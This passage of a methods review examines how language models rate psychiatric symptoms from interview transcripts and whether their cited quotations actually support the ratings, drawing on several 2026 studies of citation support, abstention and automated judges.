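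**The right period.** The same prompt has no category for past conditions. It defines "present" as mentioned in the context of the person, so last winter's insomnia would most naturally count as present. How long ago is too long depends on the codebook. *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses posts labelled for tracking outbreaks, where a symptom counts only if it occurred within 24 hours. "I had a fever last week" is a negative example there, but the PHQ-8's window includes symptoms from last week.

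Their experiment also shows that a program can learn to find symptoms without learning when they count. An ordinary trained classifier reached an average F1 of 0.871 on the standard test posts. Van Supranes and colleagues then gave it pairs of posts that differed in one respect, such as whether the person had fully or only partly recovered. It labelled both posts correctly in 34.2% of the pairs, and it was especially insensitive to differences in recovery, timing and uncertainty. GPT-4.1, given instructions but no special training, labelled both correctly in 92.0%.

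The codebook needs a rule for vague expressions of time. "Lately" normally includes the past two weeks. "It's been a terrible year" includes them too, but the last two weeks of a terrible year may have been tolerable.

Most people describe how bad a symptom is but not how often it occurs. "I was in pieces on Sunday" describes severe distress, but on only one day, which scores 0. A quotation can therefore show that a symptom occurred during the period without supporting even the lowest positive score.

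A quoted range fully supports a score only if the whole range falls within that score's band. "Four or five nights a week" is 8 to 10 days a fortnight, and the band for a score of 2 is 7 to 11 days, so the quotation fully supports a 2. "Three or four nights a week" is 6 to 8 days, which includes days from the bands for both 1 and 2, so it supports either score only partially. The interviewer would have had to ask another question to settle it.

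The system that Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe in *EDA* assesses depression from video recordings. Its text component sorts transcript passages by the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. It records the timing of each passage and whether it concerns current personal experience, history, a denial, someone else or a general discussion. It assigns no questionnaire scores, which avoids the difficulty of needing a frequency that the speaker did not give.

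Even careful human raters can misjudge hypothetical, joking or acted speech if their instructions don't say how to treat it. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these claims were untrue, but their instructions hadn't covered metaphor, satire or fiction.

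Therapy transcripts contain many statements that the speaker isn't asserting. Clients rehearse conversations with their bosses, read out negative thoughts in order to dispute them, and talk to an empty chair as if a parent sat in it. Users of chat apps ask the chatbot to play a character. Jokes are harder to classify because a person may joke about something true. The codebook should exclude acted speech outright and require raters to look for a serious statement of the same thing before they count a joke.

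The labelling rules that Van Supranes and colleagues followed reject the hypothetical statement "If I stay up late, I'll get a fever" but accept the uncertain one "I think I have fever. Is this real?", because the second speaker may well have a fever. A clinical codebook could reasonably require more certainty than outbreak monitoring does.

Showing the checker the whole turn and the one after it usually reveals when a quotation was cut too short and left out a qualification. Software can show both turns automatically once it has located the quoted words.

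**Other explanations.** Whether a physical cause matters depends on the codebook. The PHQ-8 scores how often tiredness has bothered someone, so tiredness from medication counts like any other. The diagnostic criteria for major depression exclude episodes caused by a drug or a medical condition. "I'm shattered by noon" can therefore support a point on the questionnaire without supporting the claim that the person has a symptom of depression. The participant's "since they doubled my tablets" gives only the order of events. Reading it as proof that the tablets caused the tiredness would be the first of the overstatements Wang and colleagues describe. The checker can only note that the tablets may explain the tiredness.

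### Ratings of "absent"

A model can rate a symptom 0 ("absent") because the participant denied it or because nobody mentioned it. If the interviewer asks about appetite and the participant says "No, I'm eating normally", that answer supports the rating. If nobody mentions appetite, there is nothing to quote. The only evidence is the transcript as a whole, which shows just that the subject never came up.

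Requiring a quotation for every rating works poorly when the text has nothing to quote for the correct answer. Menick and colleagues noticed this problem with Red Bull, because few web pages contain a statement that the drink doesn't give people wings. A model that must quote something can therefore find support for the false answer more easily than for the true one. Under the same requirement, a clinical model may attach a cheerful but irrelevant remark to a score of 0.

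Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, looked at how often interviewers fill such gaps by inference. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins interviewed simulated patients by text chat for about 20 minutes, and GPT-4o interviewed the same simulated patients using a similar number of messages. A form then covered ten facts, including whether the patient had children, had received psychiatric treatment before or used cannabis, with "unclear/not addressed" as an option. Shi and colleagues counted an answer as inferred if it was definite but nobody had raised the topic in the transcript.

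They report that the clinicians inferred answers in 5 of 18 cases (27.8%) and GPT-4o in 21 of 37 (56.8%). Every inferred answer was negative, and all of the clinicians' and 95% of the model's were correct. The inferences clustered on facts for which "no" is the usual answer. None concerned psychiatric illness in the family, which is fairly common.

The study is a small pilot in which clinicians conducted six sessions and the model conducted ten, across two simulated patients. The comparison appears to be based on forms that GPT-4o filled in from both groups' transcripts. If so, some of the inferences credited to the clinicians may be GPT-4o's.

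The high accuracy does not show that such answers are supported. If 5% of patients use a certain drug, a rater who never asks and always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time and will miss every user. Someone reading the finished form could not tell these guesses from answers patients gave.

In a larger comparison, a model rated symptoms "not assessable" more often than clinicians did. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, filmed psychiatrists interviewing a trained simulated patient who portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia in turn. Each of 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, watched one to three of the videos. They rated each of the 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, a catalogue common in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or "not assessable". Ten language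 models rated the transcripts. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

Lenz and colleagues compared the clinicians' most common rating for each item with the majority verdict of three runs of GPT-5.1. Nine of the symptoms, such as blunted affect and restlessness, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" in 63.0% of cases, and the clinicians never did. Both results were reasonable because the clinicians could see the patient, but the model's answers often counted as errors against a reference based on the videos. The gap was smaller for the other 91 symptoms, which GPT-5.1 rated "not assessable" in 19.4% of cases and the clinicians in 11.4%.

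Lenz and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 may apply a stricter standard of evidence, while clinicians tend to over-infer. The clinicians gave a definite rating in 44 cases that the experts considered impossible to assess. But GPT-5.1 did the same in 33 cases, more than the 28 in which it called an absent symptom "not assessable". The difference between the model and the clinicians is therefore one of degree, and part of it may be due to the prompt, which told the models to rely solely on the text.

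GPT-4o filled gaps more often than clinicians, and GPT-5.1 left more of them open. The studies used different models, instructions and kinds of fact, so neither shows how language models behave in general. It is safer for a codebook to provide separate codes for "denied" and "not mentioned", and to require a quotation only for "denied". Researchers, rather than the model, can then decide whether to score unmentioned symptoms as 0, as in one of Lin's instructions, or as missing, as Chen and colleagues do.

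Denials need as much scrutiny as admissions. When GPT-4o asked one of Shi and colleagues' simulated patients about thoughts of self-harm, the patient answered "not really", then mentioned sometimes being tired of everything. GPT-4o moved on to ask about concentration, whereas a clinician who got a similar deflection from the same simulated patient pursued it for six turns. A model rating the GPT-4o transcript could cite "not really" as evidence that suicidal thoughts were absent. The quotation would be genuine, but it would omit what the patient said next.

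### Ratings of a whole session

A rating of a therapist's empathy across a session describes what the therapist did typically or on balance, so a single remark in 50 minutes, whether warm or clumsy, cannot justify a high or low score.

Some session-level scores need less evidence than others. The experiencing scale that Yim and colleagues studied gives both the highest level a client reaches and the most common level. A single passage can show that the client reached level 5, but showing that they went no higher requires the rest of the transcript. Finding the most common level requires counting the passages at each level.

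Fu and colleagues face the same problem with video. They point out that a phrase like "frequent pauses" names a behaviour without showing where it occurs, so their system stores the start and end of every occurrence it detects. From these entries it calculates the number of occurrences, their total duration and their share of the recording. A reviewer can delete one mistaken entry and keep the rest.

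Their data also show that a single occurrence may mean little. In one collection of video blogs, the system recorded a lowered head at least once in 92.86% of the recordings labelled as depressed and in 81.97% of the others. In a second collection, the figures were 21.81% and 21.97%. A clip of someone looking down would therefore be almost worthless as evidence of depression, even though it accurately shows the behaviour.

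For empathy, the equivalent is to rate every segment of the session, or an evenly spaced sample, and report the distribution. Hull and colleagues' six-turn segments would suit this. The cited evidence would then be the segment ratings, along with a few typical passages and the worst lapse. Some codebooks instead require a global impression, which a tally of segment ratings can't reproduce. The output should then label the quotations as illustrations rather than proof.

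### Selective quotation

A quotation can be complete, current and specific and still fail to support a rating because of something said elsewhere in the transcript. Suppose a participant says early on, "I've been down every single day this past fortnight", and half an hour later, "Actually, these two weeks have been all right. I was thinking of the month before." Read with only its neighbouring turns, the first statement fully supports a 3 on the mood item, but the transcript as a whole does not. The definition of support therefore has to include every passage about the same symptom as context, however far away it is.

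A reader who sees only supporting quotations can easily miss contradicting evidence in the source. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people look for contradictions between answers and their sources. Participants found 23.4% of the contradictions with links to supporting sentences alone, 27.9% with links to whole documents, and 51.9% with links to both supporting and contradicting sentences.

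The authors suspect that supporting evidence alone gives readers a false sense of completeness. The gap between 23.4% and 27.9% is too small to establish that with 30 people, but the supporting links did not help. The material came from fields such as finance and biomedicine. Natural contradictions were rare, so people wrote most of the ones in the dataset. They may be more common in interviews, where people correct themselves and often admit more as they come to trust the interviewer.

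The obvious countermeasure is to ask the model for counter-evidence as well. Chen and colleagues' prompt asks for every relevant mention "supporting the rating", which could lead a model to leave out the rest. Fu and colleagues' text component collects passages that support each symptom, passages that count against it, and passages that qualify it. If the model reports no counter-evidence, a checker still has to search the transcript to confirm that there is none. Even a full list of passages on both sides does not show which of them produced the rating. That requires other tests, such as removing a passage and having the model rate the transcript again.

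### How much inference to allow

Suppose a participant says, "I've stopped answering my friends' messages." One competent clinician might take this as loss of interest. Another might want to know whether the participant still enjoys seeing these friends, because exhaustion, anxiety or a quarrel could also explain the silence. The PHQ-8 has no rule for deciding between these readings.

In Lenz and colleagues' study, two clinicians who had watched the same interview gave the same rating on only 65.4% of the items, even with just three ratings to choose from. Some of that disagreement will have come from raters missing things rather than drawing different inferences.

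Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, looked at inference more directly. Three trained graduate students read the reasons a model gave for its estimates of post-traumatic stress. They judged whether each of 359 claims was directly mentioned by the patient, inferred, or unsupported. They judged separately whether the model's inference was correct. Pairs of students agreed 94.8% of the time on whether a claim had support, but nearly all the claims did, so chance alone would produce high agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.424. At least one student rejected 9.2% of the claims, and a majority rejected 3.6%.

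People seem to agree more readily about dates than about implications. When Van Supranes and colleagues had two reviewers read samples of their generated posts, both recognised the intended timing in 95 of 100 posts and the intended state of recovery in 98. The figure was 74 for uncertainty and 73 for whether the evidence was direct or indirect. A codebook criterion such as "within the past two weeks" will thus do more for consistency than "clear evidence".

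A strict standard, under which only explicit reports count, lets a second person verify the result. It also limits what else can influence a score. Lin found that participants who talked more were flagged more often than their questionnaires would predict, as were participants below the cut-off who had more trauma symptoms. Lin did not establish the cause, but a rater who must point to a reported symptom is less likely to be swayed by a general impression of distress.

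The argument for a permissive standard is that people rarely describe their symptoms in the terms a questionnaire uses. GPT-5 already left most items blank in Chen and colleagues' study, and requiring explicit frequencies would leave even more blank. People who play down their troubles, or who lack words for them, would be affected most and would appear healthier than they are. Some inferences are also too obvious to reject. For example, the rules behind Van Supranes and colleagues' data accept "The doctor gave me cough syrup" as a report of a cough.

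Lin's five instructions set different standards, from rating only explicit reports to using every cue, including tone, word choice and avoidance. Switching to the explicit-only rule, which also scored unmentioned symptoms as absent, changed the screening decision for a median of 21% of participants. The figure fell to 14% when Lin made every rater select the same number of people. The standard therefore affects both how many people a system flags and which people it ranks highest, but it affects the number flagged more.

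The better standard depends on how the rating will be used. A screening programme that follows every positive result with an interview can accept generous inferences, because the interviewer will correct many of the mistakes. A trial that compares two treatments, or a note that stays in someone's medical record, needs ratings that another reader can trace to the patient's words. The checkers have to follow the same standard as the raters. Otherwise, a strict checker will report a permissive model's defensible inferences as failures of evidence, and the error rate will mostly measure a disagreement about the codebook.

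Researchers can also postpone deciding whether to accept inferred ratings. The model can mark each rating as stated or inferred, as Kaliosis and colleagues' annotators did for claims, and write out the step from the quotation to the score. A study can then run its analysis with and without the inferred ratings, and a checker who rejects "I've stopped answering my friends' messages" as evidence of lost interest can see which step to dispute.

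## How often genuine quotations fail to support the label

The sleep rating that cites "I barely slept" is an invented example. In 2026, three groups measured how often models cite text that exists but does not justify the label. One group used abstracts of cancer trials, another used clinical guidelines, and the third used synthetic psychiatric interviews.

### Labels for cancer trials

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials. For each trial, the model had to decide whether patients with localised disease, patients with metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both groups or neither could enrol, or answer "unclear". The model returned only the label in one condition and also had to copy a supporting quotation from the abstract in the other. Each model labelled every trial three times in each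 condition, giving 600 runs per model per condition.

A program accepted a quotation only if it was an exact substring of the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing. It found an exact quotation in 83.3% of GPT-5.2's runs and in 91.2% of the runs of both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the other runs contained no quotation. Of the quotations the models supplied, 96% to 99% were exact.

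The same three models then acted as judges. A judge saw only a label and its quotation, and answered "supported" or "not supported". The ranges in the table cover the three judges' results, and F1 is the average over the four labels.

| Model | Judged supported | F1, all labels | F1, exact quotations only | F1, supported labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.8–78.8% | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.924–0.947 |
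| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.0–59.0% | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.932–0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2–73.5% | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.856–0.917 |

Windisch and colleagues describe the percentages in the second column as shares of the predictions that came with evidence, but they appear to be shares of all 600 runs. GPT-5.2 gave a quotation in 506 of its 600 runs, and no whole number out of 506 rounds to any of its three published figures (73.8%, 74.0% and 78.8%). All nine published percentages do correspond to whole numbers out of 600. If the denominator is 600, the judges accepted about 88% to 93% of GPT-5.2's quotations, 71% to 78% of Claude's and 51% to 63% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 then looks much better, but more than a third of Gemini's quotations still fail.

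The design probably somewhat understates how often the quotations support the label. The judges did not see the abstract, so they could reject a quotation that only makes sense with the sentences around it. The models could quote only one continuous passage, although the evidence for the label "both" may be in two places. Nobody compared the judges' verdicts with those of human readers, and Windisch and colleagues treat the rates as approximate.

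Gemini's evidence was also less stable than its labels. Across the three repetitions, the labels agreed well (kappa 0.829), but the quotations for the same trial shared only about two-thirds of their words on average. For the other two models, the overlap was about 90%. Someone who reran Gemini to check a label would often get the same label with different evidence.

### Effects on coverage and accuracy

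Requiring a quotation reduced coverage for all three models. It fell from 86.2% to 84.3% for GPT-5.2, from 98.3% to 92.8% for Gemini and from 96.0% to 94.5% for Claude. All three answered "unclear" more often, but most of Gemini's loss came from outputs in the wrong format, which rose from 1.5% to 5.0%.

To compare accuracy, Windisch and colleagues took each model's majority answer over the three runs. GPT-5.2 went from 78.5% to 77.5% and Gemini from 93.0% to 91.0%, changes small enough to be due to chance. Claude fell from 78.5% to 72.5% (p = 0.009), or 12 fewer correct trials out of 200. These accuracies appear to count abstentions as errors, because GPT-5.2 was right more than 90% of the time when it chose a label. Extra abstentions explain less than a third of Claude's loss, so the quotation requirement must also have turned some of its correct labels into wrong ones.

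The study does not establish why. In most of the remaining errors, the models labelled a trial "metastatic" when it was also open to patients with localised disease. A model required to quote one sentence may pick one about metastatic disease and label the trial to match, which would produce such errors. But some of these labels are reasonable readings of the abstract. The two human annotators initially disagreed on nine trials, and in seven of them the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease while the full paper showed that the trial also admitted patients with localised disease.

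Discarding labels whose quotations were not exact had almost no effect on F1, as the table shows. Discarding labels that a judge found unsupported raised Claude's F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.2. With one of the judges, Gemini's F1 fell slightly, although that judge had rejected about half of Gemini's output.

The choice of judge mattered as much as the number of labels kept. When Claude judged its own quotations, it kept 73.2% of the labels, and those had an F1 of 0.856. Gemini kept 73.5% of the same set, with an F1 of 0.917. Part of any improvement may also come from dropping hard cases, since a single passage is least likely to support "both", the label on which the models made most of their errors. A study that filters its ratings this way should report which categories lose the most cases.

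A model that must supply quotations reads the whole transcript and then justifies its label. Some systems instead rate only the extracted evidence. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) tested this approach on eight speech-based items from an autism assessment. The approach lost information about the session as a whole, and its disadvantage came from the five items that the codebook defines over the whole session. The comparison was exploratory, but the result fits the earlier point that a few passages cannot justify a session-level rating.

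### Claims about clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues distinguished partial from full support, whereas the judges in the cancer study answered only yes or no. They generated 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each question, they gave all fourteen models the same guideline sections and required an answer of two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim. These conditions favoured the models because the guidelines were known to contain the answers.

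Each claim then went through four stages. A program checked whether the claim had a citation and whether the quotation was in the cited section. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the question, the claim and the quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported all, part or none of the claim. The table shows the results for three models, as percentages of all the claims each model made.

| Stage | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
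|---|---|---|---|
| Has a citation | 99.8 | 98.0 | 74.8 |
| Has a verbatim quotation | 98.3 | 98.0 | 56.5 |
| At least partly supported | 98.3 | 97.7 | 47.0 |
| Fully supported | 75.6 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
| Fully supported after a search of the same guideline sections | 92.7 | 85.1 | 38.6 |

Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims fail at each stage of the check. A quarter have no citation, and many of its quotations are inexact. Claude Opus 5 quotes almost perfectly, but its quotations only partially support three-fifths of its claims. A project that ran only a text search would rate Opus 5 as highly as GPT-5.4, although the share of claims with full support is twice as large for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini, the best of the fourteen models, fully supported 78.3% of its claims.

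Outright mismatches were rare. The fourteen models produced 7,049 claims with at least one verbatim quotation. The judge rated 55% of these claims fully supported and 43% partly supported. It rated 118 unsupported and two contradicted.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 3,145 claims with partial or no support by type of problem. In 87% of them, the claim contained something missing from the quotation. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation included the drug, the dose and the reason, but not the 12 weeks. The overstatements described in the previous section were much less common. The claim made a recommendation stronger or more certain in 293 cases, widened the group of patients in 115, and presented an association as a cause in 12.

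The nearest equivalent in a clinical rating is a quotation that shows the symptom but not how often it occurs, such as "My appetite's gone" cited to support a score of 3.

Opus 5's claims are fully supported less often than GPT-5.4's, partly because Opus 5 writes longer sentences and long claims need more evidence. But length doesn't explain the whole difference. Among claims of fewer than 25 words with a verbatim quotation, the judge found that 59.3% of Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's were fully supported. Among claims of 35 words or more, the figures were 28.1% and 72.1%.

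### Claims that were right but poorly cited

The last row of the table comes from a search for the missing evidence. When a quotation did not cover part of a claim, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the guideline sections that the rating model had read and copied text that supported the claim. A program checked that the copied text appeared in those sections. For Opus 5, the search succeeded in 316 of 345 cases and raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of its poorly supported claims therefore had a basis in the source, but the model had quoted too little of it.

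The same may happen with clinical ratings, so a quotation that doesn't support its rating is a reason to look for better evidence before discarding the rating. But the search was only for supporting text. A search of an interview would also have to collect counter-evidence, or it would lead to keeping ratings that should be rejected.

The quotations were short partly because the original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the quotations became about 27% longer. Among claims with verbatim quotations, the share that was fully supported rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Among all claims, the fully supported share rose to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and to 54.0% for Opus 5.

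With the new prompt, Opus 5 improved by about 13 points over its average with the original prompt. In three runs with the original prompt, it fully supported 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims, and the improvement is 17 points if measured from the unusually low 37.1%. GPT-4.1 mini did worse overall with the new prompt, falling from 13.2% to 8.3%, because it attached verbatim quotations to fewer of its claims.

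Researchers who ask for evidence from transcripts can easily make the same change. A prompt for the PHQ-8, for example, could ask for enough text to establish the symptom, the period and the frequency. Chen and colleagues' limit of 20 words per quotation may also lead a model to quote too little, although their format allows further quotations.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against two of the paper's co-authors, who labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. Kappa was 0.853 between the two annotators, and 0.858 and 0.810 between the judge and each annotator. Both annotators agreed with the judge on all 30 claims it had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partly supported, one annotator rated four as fully supported and the other rated five that way.

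The judge's errors in this sample were thus mostly from being too strict. If it was equally strict with Opus 5's 399 partly supported claims, the model's true figure in that run would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%, still far below GPT-5.4's. Two other judge models gave different figures but also put GPT-5.4 well ahead. Among claims with verbatim quotations, GPT-5 mini found 38.9% of Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's fully supported, while Grok 4.3 found 29.6% and 64.1%.

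### Synthetic psychosis-risk interviews

Authors of abstracts and guidelines edit them to be clear, but interviews scatter the evidence over many turns. In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) created 10,000 synthetic interviews in which they know where the evidence is. A program first sets the patient's symptoms, the correct labels and the interviewer's questions. A language model then writes only the patient's answers, one turn at a time, and cannot change the labels.

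The interviews follow Mini-SIPS, a short clinical interview for psychosis risk. The interviewer asks 24 questions about unusual beliefs, unusual perceptions and disorganised communication, and follows up on symptoms the patient reports. The final decision is whether the patient has attenuated psychosis syndrome, a high-risk state with milder or early symptoms. For this diagnosis, the patient must meet all six criteria for at least one of the three symptom groups and must not have full psychosis.

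Seven models each read 200 of the interviews, filled in the whole form in one pass and cited turn numbers as evidence. Two of them, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, left the decisions about symptom groups almost blank. The table gives the results for the other five. Its last two columns compare the cited turns with those the dataset lists as evidence.

| Model | Symptom groups, F1 | Final diagnosis, F1 | Cited turns, F1 | Cited turns, recall |
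|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.746 | 0.457 | 0.283 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.290 | 0.778 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.728 | 0.508 | 0.272 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.655 | 0.527 | 0.222 | 0.323 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.692 | 0.579 | 0.126 | 0.229 |

Ministral 8B had the best score for the final diagnosis and the worst for citing turns, so anyone who chose a model by its diagnostic score would have chosen the one with the least reliable evidence.

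Oliveira and colleagues conclude that models can make the coarse decisions but fail to cite the supporting turns, and both parts of that conclusion need qualifying. The models scored between 0.949 and 1.000 on whether the patient reported each symptom, but the program writes every denial as "No.", so no patient in these interviews answers "not really", as one of Shi and colleagues' simulated patients did.

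Three of the five models also had an identical F1 of 0.930 for ruling out full psychosis. Ruling it out is correct in 84.9% of the 10,000 interviews, so a model that did so every time would score about 0.92. The 0.930 is therefore weak evidence that the models can distinguish interviews with full psychosis from those without it.

The F1 for cited turns understates how well the stronger models perform. The dataset lists only the patient's turn as evidence, but the prompt had no instruction to leave out the interviewer's question. A model that cites both loses precision, even though a human checker would usually want to see both. Oliveira and colleagues therefore recommend recall as the fairer measure. The three strongest models recovered 63% to 78% of the listed evidence.

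The F1 scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's precision and recall. DeepSeek V4 Flash has a precision of 0.495 and a recall of 0.778, which would normally give an F1 of about 0.6, but the paper reports 0.290. The paper probably averages the measures over different sets of items. It also reports how often a model gave an answer but cited none of the listed turns. This happened on 5.6% to 9.0% of items for the three strongest models and on 23.2% for Ministral 8B.

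Some labels have no supporting turn. The program sometimes skips a follow-up question but keeps the answer in its records, so the correct form contains details that the patient never gave. A model can't cite evidence for those details and can only fill them in correctly by guessing.

Three researchers trained in psychosis-risk interviewing audited the dataset's evidence. Each read the excerpts for 15 decisions about symptom groups and rated every decision "yes", "partly" or "no" on six criteria, for a total of 270 ratings. The criteria were whether the patient describes the symptom, whether it currently happens at least weekly, whether it began or worsened in the past year, whether it causes distress, whether it affects daily life, and whether the excerpts are enough to tell if it has another explanation.

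The trained reviewers usually found the evidence sufficient. It was clearest for worsening and distress, and weaker for daily life and for other explanations. But two reviewers gave the same rating only 57.0% of the time, even though a program had planned the evidence in advance and the excerpts were labelled with the criterion they were meant to meet. The audit covered only the dataset's own evidence, not the turns that the seven models cited.

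### Comparing the three studies

These results cannot be combined into one error rate, because the researchers tested for support in different ways. Windisch and colleagues had judges decide whether one passage justified one of four labels. Zhang and colleagues required support for every detail of a sentence that often ran to more than 30 words. Oliveira and colleagues compared the turn numbers that the models cited with a list, and no one judged whether cited turns that were not on the list might also be good evidence.

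A PHQ-8 rating falls somewhere between the first two tasks, because it is a single number that combines several claims.

In both studies that used quotations, most models copied text accurately, but models that copied equally well differed greatly in how often the quoted text was sufficient to support the rating. A high rate of exact matches therefore does not show that the quotations support the ratings. A support rate measured for one model also does not apply to another model, or even to the same model with a different prompt.

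### Real interviews

Only *AnchorSIPS* uses interviews, and those are synthetic. No known study reports how often the quotations a model cites from real clinical interviews are enough to justify its ratings.

Several studies come close to measuring how often genuine quotations fail to support the label. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, three models rated 39 items for 101 cancer patients and gave brief rationales, but the clinicians adjudicated mismatched scores rather than the evidence. In *R-GCRED*, three experts, one of them a co-author, rated the evidence that a depression-screening system had extracted. Their average scores were 4.20 for grounding in the source and 3.84 for correct polarity and intensity, but these averages do not show how many extracts failed.

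In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used real interviews to study the more basic question of whether the transcript contains enough evidence for the label at all. They used psychiatric interviews with 72 patients at a Chinese hospital, scored on the Hamilton depression scale, and 271 English interviews about distress from the E-DAIC research collection, scored on the PHQ-8. For eight symptoms per person, a panel of language models judged whether the transcript was enough to tell if the symptom was present or absent. This standard is easier to meet than justifying a score from 0 to 3.

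By this measure, the transcripts contained enough evidence for only 17.1% of the 2,744 combinations of person and symptom. The figure was 74.1% for the hospital interviews and 1.9% for E-DAIC. The hospital interviews are far longer, with a median of 276 speaker turns against 60, but the two collections also differ in language, questionnaire and interview style, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. If the estimate for E-DAIC is even roughly right, almost no quotation from those interviews could support a PHQ-8 rating.

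Xu and colleagues then tested three small models on 87 of these combinations. With a direct prompt, each model gave the correct label for 52, but the transcript lacked sufficient evidence for about four-fifths of those correct answers. Another prompt required the model to quote decisive evidence from the patient and check who and what period the quotation was about. Correct but unsupported answers made up 48% to 49% of all predictions with the direct prompt and 47% to 54% with the second prompt, so the added requirements did not help.

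Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced this share to between 21% and 40%. But they then answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of the cases, and at least 69% of their correct answers still lacked sufficient evidence.

The panel's standard was strict, especially for denials. It never found sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, even when the participant clearly denied it, so every correct "absent" rating counts as unsupported. That cannot explain the whole result, because 76.0% of the symptoms that were present according to the questionnaire or scale also lacked sufficient evidence. The panel was also unreliable in other ways. When Xu and colleagues altered transcripts in controlled ways, such as by adding a later retraction, individual judge models recognised the intended effect in only 4% to 28% of cases, compared with 80% to 92% for people.

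The human labels are therefore better evidence. Two people labelled 120 combinations without seeing the panel's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The panel's final verdict matched the human labels 76.5% of the time. Where the human labels overlapped with the test of the three models, an average of 79.1% of correct answers lacked sufficient evidence by the human labels, against 81.8% by the panel's. A weakness remains in the English material because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reformatted the E-DAIC transcripts, and nobody independently checked that it had preserved their meaning.

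Two other checks on real clinical conversations, by Chen and colleagues and by Kaliosis and colleagues, gave much more favourable results. Chen and colleagues let GPT-5 leave items blank, so they checked only scores for which it had found something to cite. Kaliosis and colleagues let annotators accept inferences as well as explicit statements, while Xu and colleagues required evidence from the right period that supported every part of the label. How often evidence fails therefore depends heavily on whether the model may abstain and how much inference the checker allows.

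## Automated judges of support

Most of the support rates in the previous section are based on verdicts from judge models. Human verdicts would be better, but they take a lot of time. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks statements about hospital patients against their records. According to *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements for the VeriFact evaluation, or about seven minutes per statement.

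Automated checks of support come in three kinds. An entailment classifier is a model trained only to decide whether one text implies another. A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written instructions. The third kind is a program that compares the cited evidence with passages experts marked in advance, without using a model.

| | Entailment classifier | Prompted judge | Reference passages |
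|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A passage and a statement | The statement, the quotation, the codebook rule and some or all of the transcript | The cited passages and those the experts marked |
| Output | Entailed, contradicted or neither | A verdict for each part of the statement, with reasons | Precision and recall |
| Cost | Very low, often on a local computer | At least one model call per rating | Almost nothing to run, but experts must mark every transcript first |
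| Typical errors | Misses support that is spread over several turns | Accepts plausible claims and repeats the rater's misreadings | Rejects good evidence that the experts left unmarked |

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a statement, and estimates how likely the passage is to entail the statement, contradict it or do neither. Given "These days it's maybe one bad night a week" and "The participant has trouble sleeping nearly every night", it should return a contradiction. The classifier cannot look up a codebook, so the statement has to spell out what the score means.

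In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to delete unsupported sentences while a language model was answering general-knowledge questions. When they removed this step, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while the accuracy of the answers barely changed.

Classifiers do much worse on material unlike their training data. Chu and colleagues tested one called DeBERTa on sentences from answers and their sources. It recognised 34% of the supporting sentences in its standard form and 74% after training on examples from the same task. A clinic with no labelled examples can expect a result closer to 34%, particularly since interviews contain many fragments and half-finished answers.

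A low recall like this can make sound citations look bad. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026; unrelated to Qian and colleagues' system) used a DeBERTa classifier to check the citations that four language models gave in answers to 500 biomedical questions. With three or five retrieved abstracts per question, the classifier accepted 27% to 41% of the sentence-citation pairs. But a classifier that recognises only 34% of sound evidence would accept about 34% of the pairs even if every citation were sound. The two tasks differ, so that recall may not apply here. Still, a classifier's support rate means little until someone has measured how much sound evidence the classifier misses.

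### Reference passages

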